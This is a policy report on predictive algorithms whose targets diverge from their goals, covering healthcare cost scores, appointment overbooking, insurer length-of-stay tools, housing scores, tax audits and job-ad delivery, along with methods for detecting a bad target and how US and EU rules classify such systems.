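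The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had verified that VRS met the agreed standards. But Meta pays Guidehouse, which recalculates the results from totals Meta supplies. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and does not run test ads, so its reports are weak evidence about what users see.

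### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues provided more independent evidence by running ads with and without VRS, which they turned on by declaring an ad as housing. Meta might have rejected undeclared housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for a day. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

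VRS was effective by the settlement's measure. It reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 comparisons. The variance by sex was usually below 5 percent even without VRS.

With VRS on, ads also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Some of the gain in equality therefore came from showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other.

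VRS reduced the skew much less when the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job ad. Without VRS, Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the ad's impressions. They received 43 to 44 percent when it ran as a housing ad, close to their estimated share of the eligible audience, but 55 to 60 percent when it ran as a job or credit ad. The variance stayed above 10 percent, so the voluntary version of VRS appears to be considerably more lenient than the one the settlement required. The test measured race, using one ad and three audiences, so it doesn't show how well VRS corrects a real job ad that reaches mostly men.

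Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the parties extended it, the court no longer oversees whether Meta meets the targets, even for housing.

### The Dutch and French decisions

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination does not require intent. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that, in the institute's view, Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the discrimination.

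Global Witness brought the case with Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation where Bannor works. Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used data such as age, sex, interests and location, Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı. The campaigners' tests also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

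France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The equality body gave Meta three months to report how it would make the display of job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

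These decisions treat the delivery of job ads as a serious matter in its own right. EU law does the same by classifying AI systems that place targeted job ads as high-risk.

### Whether advertisers get what they pay for

Bannor says platforms defend their systems by arguing that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click. This is a reasonable defence of the target when the advertiser is selling shoes, and it has some force for job ads too. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which examines a live campaign offering resources to small business owners, notes that if groups respond at different rates, showing an ad to them equally will produce fewer responses, even if the predictions are perfect. An employer with a fixed budget may not want to pay for fewer responses.

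Employers want applicants, and the people most likely to click on a job ad may not be the most likely to apply. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women see an ad for electricians. Of the men, 100 click and 5 apply; of the women, 80 click and 8 apply. A system that predicts clicks will favour men, although women are more likely to apply. Employers could ask the platform to aim for completed applications instead, but these are harder to predict because they are rarer. In occupations where few women apply, that target could also worsen the imbalance in who sees the ads.

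The science-careers ad is harder for the platforms to defend, because the advertiser wanted to reach both sexes and women were more likely to click, yet the system still showed the ad to fewer women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct this with separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its anti-discrimination rules forbid targeting a job ad at one sex. The rule that keeps employers from excluding women also keeps them from paying more to reach women. An advertiser who cannot see individual bids or divide the budget by sex has not really chosen its audience.

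Meta could instead divide an advertiser's budget among demographic groups. Imana and colleagues tested this by splitting $20 equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, then comparing the results with a single campaign under VRS. The divided budget generally reached more people in every group for the same money, so at least part of the extra cost of VRS comes from its design rather than from fairness itself.

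### From unseen ads to lost jobs

All of these tests ran ads on live platforms and measured differences in who saw them. None tracked whether people went on to apply for or get a job. Lambrecht and Tucker warn that women who never see information about science careers may never apply for them, but the ad in their test led to an information website, and the study did not track what visitors did next.

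A rough calculation suggests that the harm from one campaign is small. If women had seen the science-careers ad as often as men did, they would have seen it about 548,000 more times and, at the same click rate, clicked about 970 more times. If it had been a job ad, and one click in 20 led to an application and one application in 50 to a job, women would have missed out on about one job across 191 countries. Some of the women who didn't see the ad would have found the vacancy elsewhere.

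Those application and hiring rates are invented, however, and people see job ads for years. A woman who repeatedly sees ads for teaching jobs but hardly ever for electricians' jobs might stop thinking of electrical work as a possibility, and counting missed clicks would not capture that. Meta could learn more by turning VRS on for a random half of an employer's vacancies and comparing the applicants, but it would need the employer's records to find out who was hired.

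## What the cases share and how a bad target can be detected

The table compares the six cases. For recorded service use, it covers Allegheny County's housing score rather than the stroke model, because the stroke model was only a research exercise.

| Case | Goal | Target | Source of the gap | Decision rule | Who was harmed | Evidence | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Find patients with the greatest health needs | Next year's medical cost | Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients | Identify the top 3 percent for enrolment | Black patients ranked below healthier White patients | Disparity measured; extra places simulated | New target |
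| Missed appointments | Short waits, little idle time | Whether the patient attends | Small, since attendance is what a scheduler needs to know | Double-book patients least likely to attend | Black patients who turn up | Simulated on real appointments | New decision rule |
| Length of stay | Know when a patient no longer needs the facility | Days from admission to discharge | Money, family and past coverage decisions affect stays | Stop paying near the predicted date (alleged) | Older patients who recover slowly (alleged) | Alleged in court | New decision rule |
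| Service use | House the people who would fare worst without it | Psychiatric stays, emergency visits, jail bookings | Some people avoid services or cannot reach them | Offer housing to people with high scores | People likely to stay homeless | Failure to find them measured; effects on them unknown | New target, adopted in part |
| Tax errors | Find the most unpaid tax | Overclaimed credits (inferred) | Credit errors have a maximum; hidden income does not | Audit the highest-ranked returns | Black taxpayers, especially those claiming the credit | Disparity measured; effect of the target simulated | New target, in part |
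| Job ads | Reach suitable applicants | A response, often a click | People who click may not apply | Show the ad where it wins the auction | Women who did not see some ads | Ad delivery measured; lost jobs unknown | New decision rule; sometimes a new target |

Some of the goals are debatable. An IRS official under pressure to cut improper payments might say that finding overclaimed credits is the goal, in which case the target fits it well.

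### Conditions that recur

In care management and tax audits, the gap between target and goal differed by race. In the audits, this was because Black claimants' errors more often concerned dependants, which a model of credit overclaims is designed to find. In overbooking, the target itself differed by race, since Black patients at the clinic missed more appointments, but the gap between target and goal did not. The housing score's main failure was not specific to any group, because the score barely predicted homelessness for anyone. In the length-of-stay lawsuits, the patients at risk are those who recover slowly, whatever their group.

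Five of the six systems divide something limited, such as nurses' time, housing or examiners' hours, so when a bad ranking deprives one person, another usually gains. Nursing-home coverage is the exception, because an insurer has a budget but no fixed number of days to divide, and a day it refuses to one patient does not go to another.

A bad target affects more people when the system is widely used, but a small system can have the same fault. Health systems across the United States use cost-based tools, while Allegheny County's housing score covers a single county.

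Checking accuracy only against the target is common in care management. Allegheny County's developers did better by also checking the score against deaths before launch. They still missed that it failed to predict homelessness, so a second measure helps only if it covers the part of the goal that the target leaves out. The IRS's random audits had recorded total underreporting for years before researchers used them to compare targets.

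### Three kinds of fault

In the care management, housing and tax audit cases, the main problem is a wrong target. The ranking puts people in the wrong order, so moving the cutoff does little to help. A larger care programme would reach more sick Black patients, but it would still enrol healthier White patients ahead of them. The fix is to predict something closer to the goal.

Overbooking puts a sound prediction to harmful use. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues that prediction alone can be enough when decision-makers know how changing their decision will change the outcome. Schedulers come close to this because they can calculate waiting times from who attends and when. The clinic therefore needs a scheduling objective that accounts for who waits, such as the race-aware one that worked best in the simulations, rather than a new prediction target.

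The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* lists no-show models as a case of label choice bias, on the grounds that they predict any absence when they should predict only voluntary ones. Predicting only voluntary absences would be right for a clinic that fined patients or dropped them for missing appointments, but not for one that only wants to fill its timetable.

Job advertising is mostly like the overbooking case, because the auction causes much of the harm. A system that predicted completed applications perfectly could still show a job ad to fewer women if shops outbid the employer for women's attention.

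The length-of-stay lawsuits allege that an insurer enforced a forecast as a limit on coverage. A better target or a more accurate model would not fix this, because even a good forecast is too short for some patients. The insurer would have to stop using the predicted date as a reason to end coverage and look at each patient's condition instead.

A system can have more than one of these faults. For example, past stays are both a poor measure of recovery and a dangerous limit. It makes sense to deal with the limit first, because a bad forecast does much less damage when nobody enforces it.

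*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* also suggests that if the people at highest risk would gain little from the help on offer, the organisation may need to offer them more intensive help instead of ranking them differently. None of these repairs covers that possibility.

### Writing down the goal and the target

The easiest test is to write the goal and the target in separate columns and compare them. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, uses this comparison to begin screening, the second of its four steps. The steps are to list every algorithm in use, screen each one for bias, retrain or suspend those that fail, and set up a permanent team to keep checking.

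Identifying a tool's target can take some work. In the playbook's example, the head of a population health team describes a tool as a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The reviewer learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost. To establish the goal, the reviewer then asks what decision the tool informs.

Another of its examples is a mobility score that hospitals use to decide where patients go after discharge. Hospitals want to know who cannot live at home without help, but the score measures physical movement. Two patients may move equally well, yet the one with less money may find it much harder to manage at home.

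People who know the setting can often spot such problems quickly. When Guerdan and colleagues asked data scientists about using length of hospital stay to measure how ill patients are, one pointed out that staffing and crowding could also keep someone in an emergency department for 12 hours.

Writing down the two columns shows a possible gap but not its size. The playbook rates all six examples in its table as high risk, so the ratings do little to help a hospital with fifty algorithms decide which to check first.

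### Comparing groups at equal scores

The next test requires data on a second measure of the goal. An analyst sorts people into bands by score and plots the average of that measure in each band, separately for each group. If the groups' lines differ, people with the same score have different needs on average. The analyst can also run a statistical test of the difference at the decision cutoff. The 2019 study used this method to find that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

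Brookings, a Washington research organisation, notes that auditors can do this using only the scores an algorithm produces, so the vendor does not have to reveal trade secrets. Auditors still need records of the second measure, which the vendor's customers often hold.

Which errors matter most depends on the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that used the Emergency Severity Index, a standard method for deciding who is seen first. The index relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. An unnecessary first look does little harm, but a missed emergency can be fatal, so the team concentrated on missed cases. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for these in the records. The index identified these conditions much more reliably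 in White patients than in Black patients.

The second measure may have the same fault as the target, since even blood pressure readings exist only for people who come to the clinic. The playbook recommends repeating the comparison with several measures, which works best if they depend on different things. Diagnoses, prescriptions and specialist visits all miss people who stay away, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

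### Retraining on other targets

If the records contain other plausible targets, analysts can train a model on each and compare who gets selected. In the 2019 study, predicting chronic illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, extended that experiment using the public, partly synthetic version of the data. They combined the three predictions into one score:

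score = a × predicted cost + b × predicted avoidable cost + c × predicted illness

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The researchers varied them to see which patients' selection depended on the mixture. Nearly 5 percent of patients could move into or out of the selected group. When the researchers instead kept one target and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well, this affected only about 1 to 2 percent. In this data set, the choice of target mattered more than the choice between good models of the same target.

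The method also identifies people whom every mixture selects. When 10 percent of patients could be selected, these people made up more than half of those chosen. A hospital could enrol them with some confidence and spend its time debating the rest. But all three targets depend on contact with the health system, so a sick person who never sees a doctor would rank low under every mixture.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the mixture that selected the most Black patients. It put 95 percent of the weight on illness, 5 percent on cost and none on avoidable cost. That result is reassuring about illness as a target, but it does not show that the mixture is right, because the search was designed to maximize the number of Black patients selected. Selecting more Black patients is an improvement only because separate evidence shows that the patients left out were sicker.

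### Testing for an unintended outcome

A model can also predict something its developers did not intend. The UK's welfare department wanted to find fraud but predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives this example and proposes a statistical test for the problem. The term "discriminant validity" comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression, for example, should not measure anxiety instead.

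The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not be predicting. The test then has three steps:

1. Convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. Calculate the loss for each person and outcome, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability gets further from what happened.
3. Check whether the loss is reliably higher for the unacceptable outcome than for the acceptable ones.

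A model passes if it is. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was harder to predict than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and easier than all three for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was easier to predict than all three for 91 percent. A second version, trained to hide race, also failed.

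The race result is weaker than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were White. If a score contained no information, Step 1 would give every student a 93 percent chance of being White and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the loss for a White student would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades. A useless score could therefore make race look like the easiest outcome to predict for most students. Coston introduced the separate conversion to make outcomes comparable, but lopsided outcomes still have this advantage. Without that step, both versions of the model would have passed.

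The original model's AUC is better evidence against it, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. Its AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is much weaker. Its scores correlated at 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades. The test would be fairer if it measured how much a score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

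Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The score failed the test for being under 25, though the same distortion may have contributed because young defendants are a minority. For race, it narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255, with a maximum of 0.025). Black defendants and people who were rearrested each made up roughly half of the data, so that comparison is more even. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest and 0.68 for race.

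A bad target can pass this test. A care-management score that predicted cost would probably pass a test against race, because it predicts cost much better than it predicts who is Black. The analyst would find the fault only by naming high cost as the unacceptable outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one, which would require already suspecting the target.

### Choosing inputs when the target is biased

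Developers usually give a model all the data they have, reasoning that useless inputs do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this reasoning can fail when the target differs systematically from the goal.

Their main example is the use of arrests to predict crime. Suppose Ana and Ben have each been arrested twice. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in Ana's neighbourhood and one in ten in Ben's, so Ana probably committed about 10 offences and Ben about 20. If the average in both places is 14 offences per person and people tend to move halfway back towards the average, Ana will commit about 12 offences in the next period and Ben about 17. That would lead to about 2.4 arrests for Ana and 1.7 for Ben. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for Ana, but a judge who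 reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that she is likely to commit more offences than Ben. Without neighbourhood as an input, the model would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

In symbols, let Z be the extra input, X the other inputs, Y the target and Y* the goal. For a model that is linear in Z, leaving it out improves predictions of the goal if, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs

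That is, among people who are alike in every other input, Z is associated with more of the target but less of the goal, or the reverse. The data show the direction of Z's association with the target, but usually not with the goal, because the goal usually isn't recorded.

The researchers also examined 25,918 cases of people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The data recorded rearrests but not actual offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. When they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, including it helped, because the neighbourhood then provided useful information about offending.

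In the care-management example, cutting a cost model's inputs from 150 to 128 helped it find sicker patients. This example has a firmer basis because the data include patients' later illness.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a biased target does more damage when the inputs reveal a person's group. In data sets where the inputs revealed little about group, even the most biased labels tested made no significant difference to the study's fairness measure. The playbook's advice to worry about the target and not the inputs is a little too strong, because removing inputs irrelevant to the goal can limit how much bias a model learns.

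### Rubric embeddings

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) turns this idea into a method for text. Models usually represent a document as an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its content but has no obvious meaning. A rubric embedding replaces these numbers with answers to questions that experts consider relevant.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each of which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth, then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, with b between 0 and 2.5. Models trained on the altered scores chose the top 20 percent of applicants.

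With ordinary embeddings, the share of women admitted fell to almost zero at the highest level of bias. The models did not receive gender as an input, but another model could predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the text, the AUC was still 0.81.

To measure the bias a model had learned, they made a male and a female version of each application and compared the predicted scores. The expected difference is

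learned bias = original bias + 2b × D

where D is how much more likely the male version looks to have come from a man. D was 0.91 and the original bias was −0.64, slightly in women's favour. With b at 2.5, the formula gives a male advantage of about 3.9 points on a 16-point range. Reducing D to zero would remove the added bias completely, even though the target would be as biased as before.

The researchers worked with admissions staff to develop a rubric of 396 measures, and a language model extracted these measures from the applications. Most were transcript data, such as grades in particular subjects. With the rubric, the AUC for predicting gender fell to 0.62. Models using the rubric had almost no learned bias at any value of b. Of all the methods tested, they admitted the most women and the applicants with the highest original scores.

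The test somewhat favours the rubric, because the rubric's measures came from the same guide that staff had used to produce the "true" scores. A second test used the first-year grades of enrolled students instead, and the rubric again selected better students than ordinary embeddings did. This second test is more convincing, but both tests used a single programme and a bias that the researchers had invented.

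They also found a bias that the rubric does not fix. When they raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, the rubric models learned to reward those subjects because they were in the rubric. The models still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but the quality of the class they admitted fell, eventually below that of the class admitted by the ordinary models. A cost-prediction model could fail in the same way. If doctors spent less on a disease that was common among Black patients, a model restricted to medical facts would still learn to give that disease less weight.

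### The need for an independent measure

After the first step, all these methods need evidence about the goal that does not come from the target. Equal-score comparisons use such evidence directly. Retraining shows that the choice of target changes who gets selected, but other evidence is needed to tell which selection is better. Coston's test depends on the assumption that the acceptable outcomes reflect the goal better than the unacceptable one does, and choosing inputs requires at least a guess about how they relate to the goal. Isley and colleagues could measure their success only because they had added the bias themselves.

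Checking a target takes far fewer cases than training a model, so the evidence does not have to cover everyone. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues estimated pupils' reading ability from their work in an early online lesson, then checked the estimates against proper test scores from the few schools that had them. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 among patients with the same score, sampling about 100 patients from each of two groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of one condition.

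How an organisation chooses the sample matters. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Hospitals know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Suppose 1,000 people have a normal ECG and 40 of them have the condition. Doctors test the 60 with the most worrying symptoms and find 30 cases. Another 100 people have a slightly abnormal ECG, and doctors test them all and find 20 cases.

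| | Risk among tested patients | Risk among all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 50% | 4% |
| Slightly abnormal ECG | 20% | 20% |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is the more dangerous result, and more data from tested patients would appear to confirm this.

The same problem affects a fix described in the playbook. A health organisation wanted to find people with high blood sugar, but many people had never been tested. Treating them as healthy would have hidden those with the least access to care, so the organisation trained its model only on tested patients and applied it to everyone. This approach is risky for the reason the ECG example shows. The organisation also planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk, which would show whether those predictions were right. Sending a few kits to untested people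 with low predicted risk would also show whom the model was missing.

The IRS's random audits avoid this problem because the agency does not choose returns by how suspicious they look. A nursing-home insurer could similarly ask independent clinicians to assess a random sample of patients on the day their coverage ends and record how many still need care.

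## How current rules classify these systems

Comparing a target with an independent measure of the goal takes time and money, and many organisations will not do it unless a regulator makes them. Regulators usually choose which systems to examine by their intended use, who runs them and how directly they affect people, so each rule covers some of the six cases and misses others. Most of the cases are American, so applying foreign and state laws to them means assuming that the same kind of organisation ran the same kind of system where those laws apply.

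### Medical device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion, quoted in FDA's online *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, covers software "intended for administrative support of a health care facility". Its examples include appointment schedules, population health management, decisions about eligibility for health benefits, and the analysis of past claims "to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness".

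Overbooking software is exempt because it counts as scheduling. A care-management score could be exempt either because it forecasts spending from claims or because it helps a hospital manage a whole population of patients.

Under this wording, changing a cost-based score to predict a better target slightly increases the developer's legal risk. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended predicting illness instead of cost. A developer who did so would no longer be predicting utilization and would have to rely on the exemption for population health management. That exemption would probably be enough, but FDA treats some software that predicts disease in individual patients as a device.

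nH Predict is harder to place. The exemption is for software that supports a health care facility, and an insurer is not one. But software has to have a medical purpose before it can be a device at all, and deciding what to pay for is not obviously a medical purpose. Optum's own account, that the tool helps families and providers plan a patient's care, brings it closer to one. The tool is probably still outside device law. The housing score, the tax models and the job ads have no medical purpose.

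When software counts as a device, FDA reviewers judge the maker's evidence against the intended use, so they at least learn what the software predicts. The agency doesn't have to find this out for exempt software, although it publishes reports on the excluded functions.

### The health nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The federal health department (HHS) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools" in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). It had proposed the narrower term "clinical algorithms". The final definition, in 45 CFR 92.4, covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including both paper flowcharts and machine-learning models.

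Since May 2025, section 92.210 has required hospitals and insurers to make ongoing reasonable efforts both to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

In the preamble, the department explains that the rule covers tools for allocating care, which include care-management scores, but not patient scheduling that is unrelated to clinical decisions. A clinic that double-books patients who are likely to miss appointments therefore does not have to list or examine its no-show model, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic.

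The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, which is a poor way to find a bad target. The cost-prediction algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have to identify it because of age and sex, but its inputs would not reveal a racial disparity. If the developer removed age and sex, the hospital would have no duty to identify the algorithm, even though the algorithm would still rank Black patients below healthier White patients. The ban itself applies regardless of inputs, but a hospital has to know about a disparity before it can correct it.

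An insurer's length-of-stay tool is a borderline case. The rule covers insurers that receive federal money, and nH Predict reportedly uses age as an input. But UnitedHealth could argue that the tool does not make clinical decisions. Also, the people allegedly harmed are those who recover slowly. Many are old or disabled, but slow recovery is not itself a protected characteristic.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down its gender identity provisions but left the section on decision tools in place. A year later, the government cited the rule as one reason for dropping a separate set of AI requirements, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

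### Disclosure in health records

Those separate requirements came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified software to describe any predictive tool they supply. The description, often called a "model card", must cover 31 items, including who funded the tool's development, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

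ONC's definition of a predictive tool is unusually broad, covering technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training data. Some commenters wanted ONC to limit the definition by purpose ("clinical and medical versus administrative"), level of risk, or developer. ONC (2024) rejected all three limits, reasoning that these tools could affect health care on a vast scale and that many would not fit neatly into one category.

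In ONC's examples, a model that predicts sepsis would probably count, as would one that forwards a patient's message to whoever answered similar messages before. A formula for body mass index would not, because it isn't learned from data. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a summary from a health technology association, lists predictions of health care cost and missed appointments as covered, whatever their level of risk.

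HTI-1 is therefore the only one of these rules that clearly covers overbooking. Epic's software is certified, so Epic has to describe the no-show model that Agovi and colleagues tested. The rule covers a care-management score only if the health-record company supplies it. A hospital that buys one separately, or an insurer that runs its own, gets no model card.

The required items include separate descriptions of the value the tool outputs and its intended use. A reader can compare the two, as the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends. The developer of a cost-based score did not have to explain why cost was a suitable measure of need, but readers would have been able to see the mismatch.

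This requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when a new rule called HTI-5 takes effect (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven, Healthcare Dive reported at the time. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14 and kept 39 unchanged. ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but still removed the model cards entirely. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including the risk that a model gets less accurate over time.

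ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give health care providers more choice. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, of which the model cards are only one part. Nonalgorithmic lists three reasons for dropping them:

- clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients
- the cost of compliance discouraged investment
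- FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already deal with the safety of algorithms

The first is probably true but leaves out the main use of the cards. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety. Unlike a nurse on a night shift, these committees have time to consider whether cost is a good proxy for need.

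The third reason does not hold for overbooking. ONC gave up the one disclosure rule that covered no-show models partly because of two other rules, but neither covers these models. Congress excluded scheduling software from the devices FDA can regulate, and the nondiscrimination rule leaves ordinary scheduling out of its duties on decision tools.

Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small community clinic has less power to insist.

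### Medicare's rules for insurers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, regulates the coverage decision rather than the model. A rule it issued in 2023 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. The rule has applied to coverage since January 2024.

In a memo to insurers that February, CMS gave the example of software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. An insurer may use the software, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify.

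This is close to the right remedy for a forecast that has become a limit. CMS does not require the insurer to improve its target or publish what the software predicts, and it doesn't need to, since neither would remove the limit. But the word "alone" leaves a gap, because an insurer could still claim to have complied if its staff referred patients to a doctor only once they had passed the predicted date.

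The rule also came too late for JoAnne Barrows and Gene Lokken. The general requirement that care be medically necessary already existed, but the rule's explicit example about predictions was still missing. In late 2024 CMS proposed further safeguards to keep insurers' use of AI from causing unequal access to care, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

CMS has looked more closely at its own contractors. In its six-state WISeR pilot, AI vendors help decide whether traditional Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The problems included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and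 that the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them.

Of every 100 requests, the software did not approve 38, and clinicians then approved 22 of those, or 58 percent. The software is supposed to pass doubtful requests to a clinician, so this is not an error rate. But records like this would help settle the argument over nH Predict, and CMS could collect them from Medicare Advantage insurers without seeing any source code.

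### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems by intended use. It bans a few uses and sets extensive requirements for those on a "high-risk" list. Most other systems are subject to few or no requirements.

The list includes systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. It also covers systems that reduce or withdraw such benefits. Allegheny County's housing score would clearly qualify, because the Act treats housing assistance as an essential service.

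For care management, the classification depends on who runs the programme. A public health service that used a score to choose patients would probably be within the Act, while a private hospital using the same score for its own patients might not be. The length-of-stay tool is also hard to classify. A Medicare Advantage insurer provides a public benefit under contract, which fits the description well, but the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it. If the provider's documents describe the tool as a guide to planning care, an insurer that uses it to end coverage is using it for a different purpose. The Act makes an organisation responsible as a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but a regulator would have to discover the change.

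The Act lists systems that decide the order in which emergency patients get treatment, but not those that arrange ordinary appointments, so overbooking systems are not on the list. Patients who share an overbooked slot are already eligible for care and only wait longer for it.

The EU AI Act classifies systems used to recruit or select workers as high-risk, explicitly including those that place targeted job advertisements. A platform could argue that its delivery system handles every kind of ad and has no special purpose in recruitment, but this argument would be hard for Meta to make because it asks advertisers to declare job ads and applies different rules to them.

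A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as health, finances, reliability or behaviour. All six cases involve predictions of that kind, so the exemption should rarely apply, even when a score only "informs" a doctor or official.

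Whether a tax audit model counts as high-risk under EU law may depend on what it predicts. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, states that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems, but it concerns only law enforcement. Suppose a European tax agency used a model to find people who had wrongly claimed a credit for low-paid workers. The agency would be using it to assess whether people were entitled to a benefit, which could bring the model under the high-risk rule on public assistance. A model that predicted total underreported tax would have no such connection to benefits. An agency that switched from the first model to the second, as Elzayn and colleagues recommend, could therefore move its system out of the high-risk category.

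The Act has the strictest requirements of these laws about targets once a system is classified as high-risk. The developer's technical documentation must state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explain the main design choices. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer of a cost-based score would have to document that it uses spending as a measure of need. The Act doesn't specify a test of that assumption, such as comparing the health of patients with equal scores, but a regulator who read the document would know which test to ask for.

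None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the list. Private companies' systems on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

### US federal agencies

The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and give people a way to challenge the results. The deadline for existing systems was April 2026.

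The memo does not bind private companies or local governments, so it does not cover five of the six cases. A Veterans Affairs hospital that scored patients for extra care would have to comply, but the academic hospital in the 2019 study would not.

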